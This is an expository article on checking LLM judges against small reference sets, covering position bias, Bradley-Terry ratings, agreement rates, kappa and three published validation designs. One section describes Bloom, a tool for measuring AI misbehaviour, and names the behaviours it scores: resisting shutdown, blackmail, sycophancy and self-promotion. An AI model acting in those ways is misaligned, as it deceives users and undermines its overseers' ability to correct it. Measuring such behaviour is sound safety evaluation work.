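# Validating an LLM judge against a small hand-curated reference set

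## What an LLM judge is and how a reference set tests it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to compare or score texts. Such judges rank chatbot answers, label data and help decide which web pages go into the training data of new language models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human voters on chatbot answers. LLM judges are attractive because they can rate millions of texts, but nobody can check that many ratings by hand. Researchers therefore often test the judge beforehand on a reference set, a few dozen texts whose quality they consider obvious.

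### One question, asked over a whole corpus

A person needs a few seconds to decide which is better written, the opening of F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *This Side of Paradise* or a Yelp restaurant review that warns against the sushi because "tbh it's not really that much better". Both texts come from the test material of *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to rate a corpus of 254 million passages, or about 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At three minutes a passage, one person would need more than six thousand working years to read the corpus once.

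Instead, they gave GPT-3.5 a prompt containing two excerpts, labelled A and B, and asked which one "has a more polished and beautiful writing style". They told it to disregard the texts' language, length and order, and to reply with a single letter. Writing style is the criterion here, meaning the quality the question is about, and the 254 million passages are the target corpus.

A judge can compare two texts and answer with the letter of the one it chooses, which is a pairwise choice. It can also grade one text alone, say from 1 to 10, which is a pointwise score. Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Ten texts make 45 pairs, and 254 million make about 32 quadrillion, which is too many to judge. Pointwise scoring needs only one query per text, but it may miss small differences, and the grades are likely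 to shift when a different model does the judging.

Wettig and colleagues compared an LLM's pairwise choices with its scores from 1 to 10 on ten texts that they had ranked themselves, from a Fitzgerald passage down to a string of random characters. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order as the human ranking minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise choices reached 0.79, or about 40 of the 45 pairs in the expected order. Scores reached 0.61 and varied more from run to run. Pairwise choices may have done better because a judge comparing two texts doesn't need to hold a fixed standard, as it does when scoring. But ten texts and one model from 2023 are weak evidence about current judges.

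### Why researchers ask about each pair twice

In pairwise judging, the judge may change its answer if the two texts swap places in the prompt, even though neither text has changed. This is position bias, the tendency to favour a text because of where it appears.

To provoke position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders in 65% of cases, and when its choice changed with the order, it mostly favoured the answer shown first. An early Claude model was consistent in only 24% of cases. Newer judges do better on average, though the size of the bias varies by model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on chatbot answers and measured how far the first slot's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.4 percentage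 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. This measure averages over all pairs, so a judge would score zero if position swayed it towards the first slot on some pairs and towards the second on equally many.

Swapping the order of two texts often reverses a judge's choice when the texts are nearly equal. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between news summaries of almost the same length. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They interpret this as judges falling back on position when they must choose but detect little difference in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, also found reversals mostly on pairs close in quality.

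It is hard to predict which slot the bias will favor. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tried, the judge favored the slot next to the news article, so moving the article from before the summaries to after them could reverse the bias. The bias also varies with the material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), also a test on summaries, order swayed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in only one. On the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used, the same model showed a departure of only 4.1 points.

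Position bias comes partly from how language models process text. In most of them, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Early tokens therefore influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, and each further layer compounds the effect. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified network with enough layers, the first token comes to dominate the context of every other token. Common positional encodings, which represent how far apart tokens are, have the opposite effect because they weaken the influence of distant text and so favour what came last. The balance between the two effects differs from model to model, so the theory can explain a bias toward earlier or later text but does not predict which one a given judge will show.

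*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) documents a position bias in pointwise scoring too, caused by the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise called a tie. Wettig and colleagues asked repeatedly in both orders and averaged the replies into a confidence between 0 and 1. Under either rule, a judge that always picks the first text is recorded as having no preference. Asking in both orders keeps the order of the texts from being mistaken for a difference in quality, but it doesn't make the judge better at detecting real differences.

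### From choices to ratings

To filter a corpus, researchers need a number for each text, and pairwise choices do not supply one directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, provides the link. It assigns each text a rating s and assumes that the probability of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(B beats A) = σ(s_B − s_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

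The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal ratings give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as B pulls ahead.

Suppose A is the sushi review, B is a competent news report, and the judge compares them ten times in each order. It picks B all ten times when B comes first and eight times when B comes second. B therefore wins 18 of 20 comparisons, so the estimated probability that the judge picks B is 0.9. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives s_B − s_A = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Only differences matter in this model, so we can set the review's score to 0, which makes the report's score about 2.2.

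If the Fitzgerald passage beats the report in 15 of 20 choices, its score is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, above the report's, which puts it at 3.3. The model then predicts that the judge would pick the passage over the review with probability σ(3.3), or about 0.96, though the judge has never seen that pair.

Real choices rarely fit together so neatly. With many pairs, researchers look for the ratings that make the whole record of choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. A unanimous pair shows which text is ahead but very little about how far. If B wins 20 times out of 20, a rating difference of 8 explains the result practically as well as a difference of 80. The distances between ratings therefore come from pairs on which the judge sometimes picks one text and sometimes the other.

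Even then, the sampled pairs cover only a tiny part of the corpus, so Wettig and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict s from the text and used it to rate all 254 million passages. Any systematic mistake in the judge's choices can pass into those ratings, which is why the judge needs checking first.

### What the check consists of

Suppose researchers collect ten texts they consider well written and ten they consider badly written. These twenty texts are a reference set. Matching every good text with every bad one gives 100 pairs, and the expected label for each pair is the text the researchers consider better. If the judge picks that text in 94 pairs, its agreement rate is 94%. The same check works for pointwise scores once the researchers specify which grades count as right.

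Researchers usually check an LLM judge against a reference late in the work. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reviewed how people use LLM judges and found a common sequence. Users choose the cases and the criterion, build a prompt, try out models and wordings, settle on one version and use it to score everything. They then report how well the scores match a reference they choose. A small hand-curated set can serve as that reference. It takes little effort to build, and researchers can use it before the large run as well as after.

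Two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help in interpreting the result. Reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. A judge that prefers the novel to the review on both Monday and Tuesday is reliable on that pair. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Chehbouni and colleagues adopt an account in which scores are valid when people can meaningfully interpret them in terms of the concept as its users have defined it. A judge of writing style whose choices follow text length lacks validity, however consistent those choices are.

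A judge can give consistent verdicts without measuring what it is meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable and measures nothing. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge which always chose slot A would also be perfectly consistent. They found milder cases in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave almost the same verdicts on every repetition but both heavily favoured one slot.

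### Clear-cut cases in place of an answer key

Writing style has no answer key like that of an arithmetic test, because competent readers differ over it and no instrument shows its true value. Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term construct validity for the question that arises when no outside standard fully defines the quality being tested and investigators must rely on indirect evidence.

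One indirect way to test a judge is to have it rank pairs of texts whose order seems beyond dispute. Readers who disagree about which of two decent essays is better will mostly agree that a passage of Fitzgerald is better written than a spam message. If the judge misranks such a pair, something is wrong with it, and we can learn this without first defining good style.

Psychologists call the method known-groups validation. *The Measurement of Attitude* (Thurstone and Chave, 1929) describes an early example, a questionnaire on attitudes towards the church. Thurstone and Chave asked students whether they attended church frequently and whether they were active members. Those who answered yes to either question fell into the favourable half of the scale by nearly ten to one, although a considerable number of people in the unfavourable half also went to church.

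Cronbach and Meehl took this as a model case. Going to church differs from liking it, so attendance could not serve as an answer key for the questionnaire. But if churchgoers and others had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire. They expected scores to match attendance only roughly, because the two groups overlap in their attitudes, and they regarded too close a match as a sign that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

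A reference set of clear-cut texts applies this plan to documents, but with much less overlap between the groups. Churchgoers include people who are lukewarm about religion, while curators who want obvious cases leave out texts of middling quality. A judge that can recognise good writing should therefore agree with the curators' labels almost every time.

### From the agreement rate to trust in the ratings

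The agreement rate describes the judge's answers on the reference set, but researchers want to know whether they can trust its ratings on the target corpus. To infer this from the agreement rate, they have to make five claims, listed below for the example of writing style.

1. The figure is not luck. Had the curators happened to pick other texts of the same kinds, the judge would have agreed with them about as often.
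2. The judge was right for the right reason. It chose the novel over the review because of the writing, and not because of a shortcut, meaning some other feature, such as genre or spelling, that also yields the expected labels.
3. The expected labels are right. The texts that the curators put on the good side really are better written, and the label records more than the taste of the few people who assembled the set.
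4. Success carries over to ordinary pairs. A judge that can tell a novel from spam can also tell which of two middling blog posts is better written, and most of a web corpus looks more like the blog posts.
5. The resulting ratings serve their purpose. If the aim is to select training text, then a language model trained on the highly rated passages turns out better for it.

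## How three research teams built and used small reference sets

An agreement rate supports these five claims more or less strongly depending on which texts the researchers picked, who labelled them and what they asked the judge to do. Wettig and colleagues published these details for their check of GPT-3.5, along with the number of Yelp reviews. Later projects have borrowed from their method.

### Forty good texts against forty bad ones

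They tested four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They wanted criteria that apply to many kinds of text, require some understanding of the content, produce few ties, and complement one another.

The four prompts share a template and differ only in how they complete its opening sentence, "Compare two text excerpts and choose the text which". For educational value, the sentence continues with "has more educational value" and gives examples such as clear explanations and step-by-step reasoning. For facts and trivia, the judge looks for specific facts and obscure trivia over common knowledge, and for expertise, it chooses the text that takes more prior knowledge to understand. The template then instructs the judge to disregard language, length and order, to infer the excerpts' context because they are cut off, and to choose one even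 though they may be similar in quality. The judge must reply with a single letter, so it cannot declare a tie.

Wettig and colleagues found this wording by trial and error, looking at how GPT-3.5 responded to a few examples from SlimPajama, the public corpus they meant to rate. The word "beautiful" led the model to favour literary writing and "polished" led it to favour academic writing, while adding "trivia" helped it pick out facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. The system message, a standing instruction that precedes the prompt, worked better when it was the generic "You are a helpful assistant" than when it described an expert in all subjects.

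For each criterion, they then handpicked 40 web documents they considered strong and 40 they considered weak. Pairing every strong document with every weak one gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs. The table lists the sources as published, with the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 chose the strong document.

| Criterion | Strong documents | Weak documents | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10 books of fiction, 2 texts by Shakespeare, 6 well-known speeches, 11 Wikipedia articles with "featured" status, 8 academic papers, 3 rulings of the Supreme Court | 10 Yelp reviews, 10 spam messages, 10 tables or lists, 5 Amazon product reviews, 3 spam e-mails from the Enron collection | 97.6% |
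| Facts and trivia | 21 niche Wikipedia articles, 12 lists of fun facts, 7 trivia sections from the film site IMDb | 15 Wikipedia summaries of Pixar films, 15 books, 5 poems, 5 textbook explanations | 91.9% |
| Educational value | 13 Khan Academy explanations, 8 science textbooks, 6 history textbooks, 5 high-level Wikipedia articles | 10 reality TV transcripts, 10 fantasy or science fiction books, 10 niche Wikipedia articles, 7 gossip news posts, 3 obscure WikiHow articles | 98.2% |
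| Required expertise | 15 Wikipedia articles, 12 technical academic papers, 9 advanced textbook excerpts, 4 patents or laws | 10 WikiHow articles, 10 children's books, 5 nursery rhymes, 5 other how-to articles | 98.5% |

On 1,600 pairs, these rates mean about 38 wrong choices for writing style, 29 for educational value and 24 for expertise, but 130 for facts and trivia. The number for facts and trivia is probably higher because some of its weak documents are full of facts. A summary of a Pixar film, for example, consists almost entirely of specific statements about a fictional world, and the word "trivia" had made GPT-3.5 more likely to count these. The overall rate can't confirm this because it doesn't show which pairs were judged incorrectly.

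The curators labelled documents as strong or weak for each criterion separately, rather than by general quality. Niche Wikipedia articles are strong examples for facts and trivia but weak ones for educational value. Fiction is strong for writing style, but fantasy and science fiction books are weak for educational value. A judge that applied the same general standard of "good text" to every criterion would therefore do badly on at least one. However, the strong and weak examples within each criterion also differ in genre, so a judge might be able to tell them apart by genre alone.

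Some of the published counts do not add up to 40. The table lists only 38 weak documents for writing style, 32 strong ones for educational value and 30 weak ones for expertise. If these lists were complete, the three criteria would have 1,520, 1,280 and 1,200 pairs. Wettig and colleagues report 1,600, so the table probably leaves out some sources. The article is also inconsistent about whether the team used the documents to tune the prompts as well as to test them.

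Wettig and colleagues don't say whether GPT-3.5 saw the reference pairs in both orders. They describe using both orders only for the pairs they collected later to train their rating model. If they showed each reference pair in only one order, position bias could have raised or lowered the agreement rate, depending on whether the strong documents tended to come first or second.

After the check, they sampled 500,000 documents from SlimPajama and had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs on each criterion. They drew 200,000 pairs at random from the whole corpus and 50,000 from within five specialist sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. They did not choose any of these pairs for being obvious. They then trained a smaller model on the results, and it agreed with GPT-3.5 on more than 93% of held-out choices.

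### Twenty texts on a five-point scale

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, set out to rate 447 billion tokens from the same corpus. They thought earlier criteria relied too much on human intuition, so they had GPT-4 propose new ones. They collected the documents in the top and bottom 2% by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and asked GPT-4 what made each one hard or easy to predict. They refined the answers into 13 criteria, including coherence, creativity and professionalism, and added an overall score.

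Their prompt asks for pointwise scores, so GPT-4 reads one document, thinks step by step and grades it from 1 to 5 on all 14 criteria. They got more nuanced ratings from a system message that presented the model as an expert on text quality than from the generic one. Wettig and colleagues had found the generic message better, but with a different model, task and expert description, so the two results don't settle which kind of message works better for a judge.

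To build the reference set, Peng and colleagues had an independent group give preliminary ratings to a pool of documents. They then chose ten high-rated and ten low-rated documents to create a distinct gap in quality between the two sets. They shuffled the twenty documents and gave them to five annotators who had not seen them before. Each annotator graded every document from 1 to 5 on each criterion. GPT-4 then graded the same documents, and its grades agreed with the annotators' majority vote in over 95% of cases.

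In this design, one group of people sorts the texts and a separate group of annotators supplies the expected labels. If the first group puts a mediocre document on the high side, the annotators can correct the mistake by giving it a 3. Wettig and colleagues instead took each label from the side where the curators placed the document, so a judge that read a misplaced document correctly would be marked wrong.

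The description leaves the size of the set unclear. The main text describes twenty documents that the annotators graded on every criterion. The appendix describes two sets of ten for each criterion and says they were also used for prompt tuning. With the 13 criteria it lists, that would make 260 documents. It names types of sources but gives no counts. The examples of high accuracy come from academic journals, technical manuals and professional reports, and those of low accuracy come from social media posts, personal blogs and informal e-mails. For creativity, the high examples are poetry and artistic critiques, and the low ones are technical documents, standard e-mails and lengthy legal texts.

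The figure of over 95% is also hard to interpret. It presumably pools the 14 criteria, since with twenty documents, a single criterion could exceed 95% only with a perfect score. If so, at most 13 of the 280 grades differed from the majority. Peng and colleagues do not explain whether a 4 from GPT-4 counts as agreement when the annotators chose 5, or what they did when the annotators split two, two and one. They say a kappa coefficient, which corrects agreement between raters for chance, confirmed the annotators' consistency, but they give no value. They call the validation subjective and hope that others will develop "a more rigorous method".

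One research team used GPT-4's grades for about 357,000 documents to train a small model, which then rated the whole corpus. The small model's overall score matched GPT-4's on 81.3% of test documents.

### Forty transcripts from the whole range of scores

An LLM judge can also rate a model's behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that measures how often a language model shows a particular behaviour, such as resisting its own shutdown or encouraging a user's delusions. A researcher describes the behaviour. One model invents situations that might bring it out, and a second simulates the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model being tested. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

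While developing the tool, Gupta and colleagues read transcripts and repeatedly revised the judge's instructions when they found mistakes. After settling on a final version, they selected 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, including blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion. The transcripts came from different models and varied in length and setting. The researchers scored them by hand and had 11 candidate judges score them too (the appendix gives the number as 12).

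They compared the scores with Spearman's correlation, which asks whether two raters put the same items in the same order. Each rater's scores become ranks, and with n items and no ties the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an item. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1 and unrelated orders give about 0. If a person and a judge rank five transcripts identically except that the judge swaps the second and third, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

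Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues think both did well partly because the team had revised the prompts in response to these two models' mistakes. They judged most of the other candidates acceptable but OpenAI's o4-mini and OSS 120b less suitable.

Gupta and colleagues picked these transcripts from across the range of scores, so unlike a set of clear-cut pairs, this one includes middling cases on which careful readers may differ. A judge with a correlation of 0.86 on such a set could be better or worse than one with 98% agreement on novels and spam, because the two figures measure different things and can't be converted into each other.

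Spearman's correlation also doesn't measure whether one scorer is consistently higher than the other. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than the researchers did would still have a correlation of 1, provided it stayed within the scale, but it would push many transcripts past the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 agreed with the researchers most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one scored a transcript low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were highly technical, and others showed borderline behaviour that Opus 4.1 and the researchers had interpreted differently.

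Choosing transcripts from the whole range raises the correlation between a person's scores and a judge's, because the transcripts differ more in severity. Suppose the severity of a behaviour has a standard deviation of 2 points across transcripts, and the person and the judge each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their scores then have an ordinary correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the standard deviation of severity is only 1 point, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took 300 samples evenly from the low, middle and high thirds of its judges' scores, and notes that this widened range benefits the agreement figures. The 0.86 may likewise be higher than the correlation on an ordinary run in which nearly every transcript scores 1 or 2.

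With 40 transcripts for 12 behaviours, there are only three or four per behaviour. The correlation measures the judge across all 12 behaviours together, so it can't show whether the judge is good at recognising blackmail in particular.

Gupta and colleagues ran a second test that is closer to the known-groups method. For each of ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, they wrote a system prompt that made a Claude model display it. They then ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, hiding the system prompt from the judge. The scores clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. Without that check, they could have mistaken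 their own wrong expectation for a failure of the judge.

### The designs compared

| | Wettig and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 40 strong and 40 weak per criterion | 10 high-rated and 10 low-rated (per criterion, according to the appendix) | 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours |
| Sources | Web documents of contrasting genres, with counts | Contrasting document types, without counts | Conversations generated by the tool itself |
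| Who labelled | The authors | Five annotators, after an independent group had sorted the texts | The authors |
| Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 11 candidates |
| Form of judgement | Pairwise choice | Pointwise score, 1 to 5 | Pointwise score, 1 to 10 |
| Statistic | Agreement rate over 1,600 pairs | Agreement rate with the majority vote | Spearman correlation |
| Result | 91.9% to 98.5% | Over 95% | 0.86 for the best judge, 0.75 for the second |

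The three designs have different chance baselines. A judge that guesses would be right on about 50% of the pairs in the first design, match about 20% of the grades in the second if only exact matches count, and have a correlation near 0 in the third. The designs also detect different faults. The first two would expose a judge that can't tell a polished text from a poor one, but they contain few or no middling texts. The third could expose a judge that recognises the extremes but misjudges the texts in between.

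### Checks in later projects

Other researchers have used the educational-value prompt with newer judges. *MuRating* (2025) used Wettig and colleagues' prompt to have GPT-4o compare 300,000 pairs of documents for $9,740, to help select training text in 17 languages. The 98.2% agreement rate may not apply to other judges or documents, since Wettig and colleagues measured it with GPT-3.5 on their own test documents.

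Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, follow the same method more closely. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare educational web pages in both orders on criteria such as factual accuracy and pedagogical structure, and trained a smaller model to score 322 million documents. They report no human reference set for the judge. Their main figure, 91.7%, is the share of held-out pairs on which the smaller model predicts the judge's choice. It measures how well the smaller model copies GPT-4.1-mini, including its mistakes.

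Garrod and colleagues also compared the ratings with labels from outside the project, using about 15,800 teaching materials already labeled by education level. The ratings for educational level and for suitability for primary schools correlated with those labels at 0.62 and 0.64. They call this an indirect indicator of validity. It supports the criteria that concern a text's audience, but they filtered the corpus using the ratings for factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure, and the comparison provides little evidence that those ratings are right.

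Some projects use a second language model as the reference. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) released more than three billion document annotations covering 18 properties. The team tested its small annotating models on 3,000 documents, far more than a handpicked set usually contains, but took the expected labels from Gemini-3-Pro. The best model reached 0.779 on a combined agreement score. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases, in which case high agreement could hide errors that human raters would notice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score answers for alignment and checked it against GPT-4.1-mini. On 100 answers, balanced across low, middle and high scores, the two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.602. Agreement this low shows that at least one model is unreliable or applies the criterion differently,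 but it doesn't show which one.

For *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) drew their reference set from Dolma, the open corpus of three trillion tokens they were studying. They wanted to measure features of storytelling in it, such as conflict and sensory detail. They sampled 400 short passages, mostly ones that an earlier classifier had marked as likely narrative. One author labelled them all, and two other people labelled part of the set as a check. For the features of character and setting, the team used half the passages to compare three candidate judges and kept the other half to test the smaller model that would rate about 13 million passages.

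Johnson and colleagues measured agreement with alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The judges averaged 0.71 on these features, ranging from 0.49 to 0.88. The human labellers scored about the same, with 0.75 on character and 0.69 on setting, so the judges' average is better than it looks beside rates above 95%. People also disagree on ordinary passages, and a judge can hardly be expected to match a label more closely than a second careful reader does. The team chose the open model Gemma because it was cheap and performed well enough.

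Agreement between people is a similar yardstick for LLM judges of transcripts. *C-World* (2026) concerns AI agents that operate a computer, and its check is about as small as Gupta and colleagues'. Human annotators ranked the agents' attempts at 40 tasks. Their rankings correlated with each other at 0.773 on average, and the LLM judges' rankings correlated with the annotators' at about 0.69 to 0.76. Gupta and colleagues don't report agreement between people, so it is unclear how much room for improvement their 0.86 leaves.

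In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed 25 of 626 records of AI agents doing research. They agreed with the LLM's annotations in 95.7% of cases and with each other in 92.6%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studies sycophancy. Three of its authors labelled 299 answers according to whether the model had agreed with the user inappropriately, and each pair gave the same final label in 91% to 97% of cases. The LLM grader found inappropriate agreement somewhat more often than they did, which an agreement rate alone would not show.

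## What an agreement rate counts

An agreement rate depends on what researchers count as right when a judge calls a tie, refuses to answer or changes its choice with the order of the texts. It also depends on whether they correct for lucky guesses. These decisions can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the judge's answers stay the same.

### The formula, and nine pairs scored two ways

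Take a reference set with m high texts and n low texts, in which the expected label of every pair is the high text. There are m × n pairs. A pair earns a credit of 1 if the judge chooses the high text and 0 if it chooses the low one, and the agreement rate is

A = (sum of the credits) / (m × n).

Suppose researchers have three high texts and three low ones, and ask the judge to compare each of the nine high-low pairs in both orders. For each pair, the table shows how many times out of two the judge chose the high text.

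| | Restaurant review | Product review | Spam message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Speech | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Academic paper | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The judge chose the high text both times on six pairs and the low text both times on one. On the other two pairs, its choice flipped with the order. If the high text has to win in both orders, a flip counts as zero and A is 6/9, or 67%. If a flip counts as half, A is 7/9, or 78%, which is also the share of the 18 single answers that were right. Some researchers drop flips, which would give 6/7, or 86%.

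*JudgeBench* (2024) tests a judge on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, showing each pair in both orders. The judge is right if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Two ties or two contradictory choices count as wrong, because they suggest that the judge is guessing or can't tell the answers apart. The same reasoning suits pairs in which the curators believe one text is plainly better.

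Zheng and colleagues treated contradictory choices as ties and reported agreement with human voters both including and excluding ties. GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included, and on 85% of the 859 votes that remained without them. The gap was wider in one comparison in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), where two LLM judges gave the same verdict in 30.5% of cases, but the rate rose to 86.5% when a tie from either judge counted as agreement with any verdict.

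The scoring of flips may also have affected the 97.6% that Wettig and colleagues report for writing style. If they asked about each pair in both orders and gave half credit for flips, the figure could be as low as 95.2% under the strict rule, which gives flips no credit. It would be that low if every wrong answer came from a pair the judge got right in the other order.

### Ties and refusals

Excluding ties makes a judge that often declares them look more accurate than it is. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two passages and found tie rates from about 24% to over 45%. The models seldom chose the worse passage. They mostly failed to tell the two apart, and an accuracy figure that excludes ties doesn't count those failures.

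Pointwise scores produce many more ties than direct comparisons do. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so its scores tied on 66.5% of pairs. When the same model compared pairs directly, it tied on 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison found the better one 78.5% of the time.

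Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish three kinds of tie. A tie between equivalent answers is correct, a tie on a borderline pair may express reasonable doubt, and a tie on a pair where people see a real difference loses information. When they told judges more and more firmly to ignore citations and similar decoration, the judges stopped favouring decorated answers but also began to call ties on pairs where human annotators had confirmed a moderate difference. On a reference set of clear-cut texts, every tie loses information in this way, so it should count against the judge.

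An agreement rate also needs a rule for refusals and unreadable replies. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which tests different judge set-ups on chatbot answers, treats a pair as missing if the reply in either order contains no readable verdict. Retries varied by judge. The program for Gemini asked again after a failure, fourteen failed Claude prompts were rerun several days later, and GPT-4.1 prompts were not retried. Missing pairs can bias an agreement rate if the judge refuses mostly on one kind of text, such as spam that advertises sex or drugs.

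*JudgeProfile* (2026) deals with this by reporting the agreement rate on cases where both judges reached a verdict, along with the share of cases where they did. For the nine pairs above, that would be 86% agreement at 78% coverage. Multiplying the two gives the strict figure.

### The same count as a Mann-Whitney statistic

Pairing every high text with every low one reproduces a much older calculation. Suppose the judge in the example gives each text a hidden score. The high texts get 8 for the novel, 6 for the speech and 5 for the paper, and the low texts get 6 for the restaurant review, 5 for the product review and 2 for the spam message. The judge chooses the text with the higher score and breaks ties by position. These scores produce exactly the table above.

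The Mann-Whitney statistic, U, compares two groups of scores by counting the pairs in which the member of the first group scores higher, plus half the ties. Here U = 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing by the 9 pairs gives 7/9, the agreement rate with half credit for flips. This is also the probability that a random high text beats a random low text, if a coin toss settles ties.

The same number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. The curve comes from lowering a threshold through the scores from the top and plotting, at each step, the share of high texts that have reached the threshold against the share of low texts that have. The curve rises by 1/m when the threshold passes a high text and moves right by 1/n when it passes a low text. Each move to the right adds a strip of area whose height is the share of high texts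 already passed, which are the ones that scored above that low text. The total area therefore includes 1/(m × n) for every pair in which the high text scored higher. A tied pair adds half that amount, because the curve moves diagonally when a high and a low text tie.

The link to the ROC curve holds only if the judge's choices match a ranking of the texts by score. A judge that answers pair by pair might choose the novel over the restaurant review, the review over the speech, the speech over the spam message, and the spam message over the novel. No set of scores fits these four choices, so we can still count agreement but can't draw an ROC curve.

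An agreement rate counts only comparisons between a high and a low text, so a judge could reorder the three high texts among themselves, or the three low ones, without changing the result. With 40 high and 40 low texts, 1,560 of the 3,160 possible pairs are within one group, so the check covers only about half of the full ranking.

An agreement rate also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. A judge that scores every high text 5.1 and every low text 5.0 reaches 100%, and so does one that scores them 10 and 1. The sizes mattered to Wettig and colleagues because they sampled training documents with a probability that grows exponentially with the rating.

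### Converting Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau also counts pairs, so it converts directly into an agreement rate. If C of N pairs are in the expected order, D are in the opposite order and none are tied, then C + D = N and

τ = (C − D)/N = 2A − 1, so A = (1 + τ)/2.

Wettig and colleagues ranked ten texts. GPT-3.5's pairwise choices had a tau of 0.79 with that ranking, which gives an agreement rate of 89.5%. Its scores had a tau of 0.61, which would give 80.5% if there were no ties, but ties are likely with ten texts on a ten-point scale.

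The same model, judging the same criterion, reached 97.6% on the curated pairs. It did worse on the ten texts, probably because some of the pairs they form are adjacent in the ranking, such as a scientific abstract in second place and a featured Wikipedia article in third. The conversion puts the two figures on one scale, but they still come from different pairs.

### Cohen's kappa and the chance level

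A judge that tosses a coin agrees with half the expected labels of a pairwise test. Cohen's kappa measures how far a judge gets from the chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The value of p_e is the sum of one product per label: the share of cases in which the first rater uses that label times the share in which the second does.

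In a pairwise test, the labels A and B refer to the two slots. If the high text is in slot A in half of the pairs, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 however often the judge picks each slot, and kappa simplifies to twice the agreement rate minus 1. An agreement rate of 97% then gives a kappa of (0.97 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.94.

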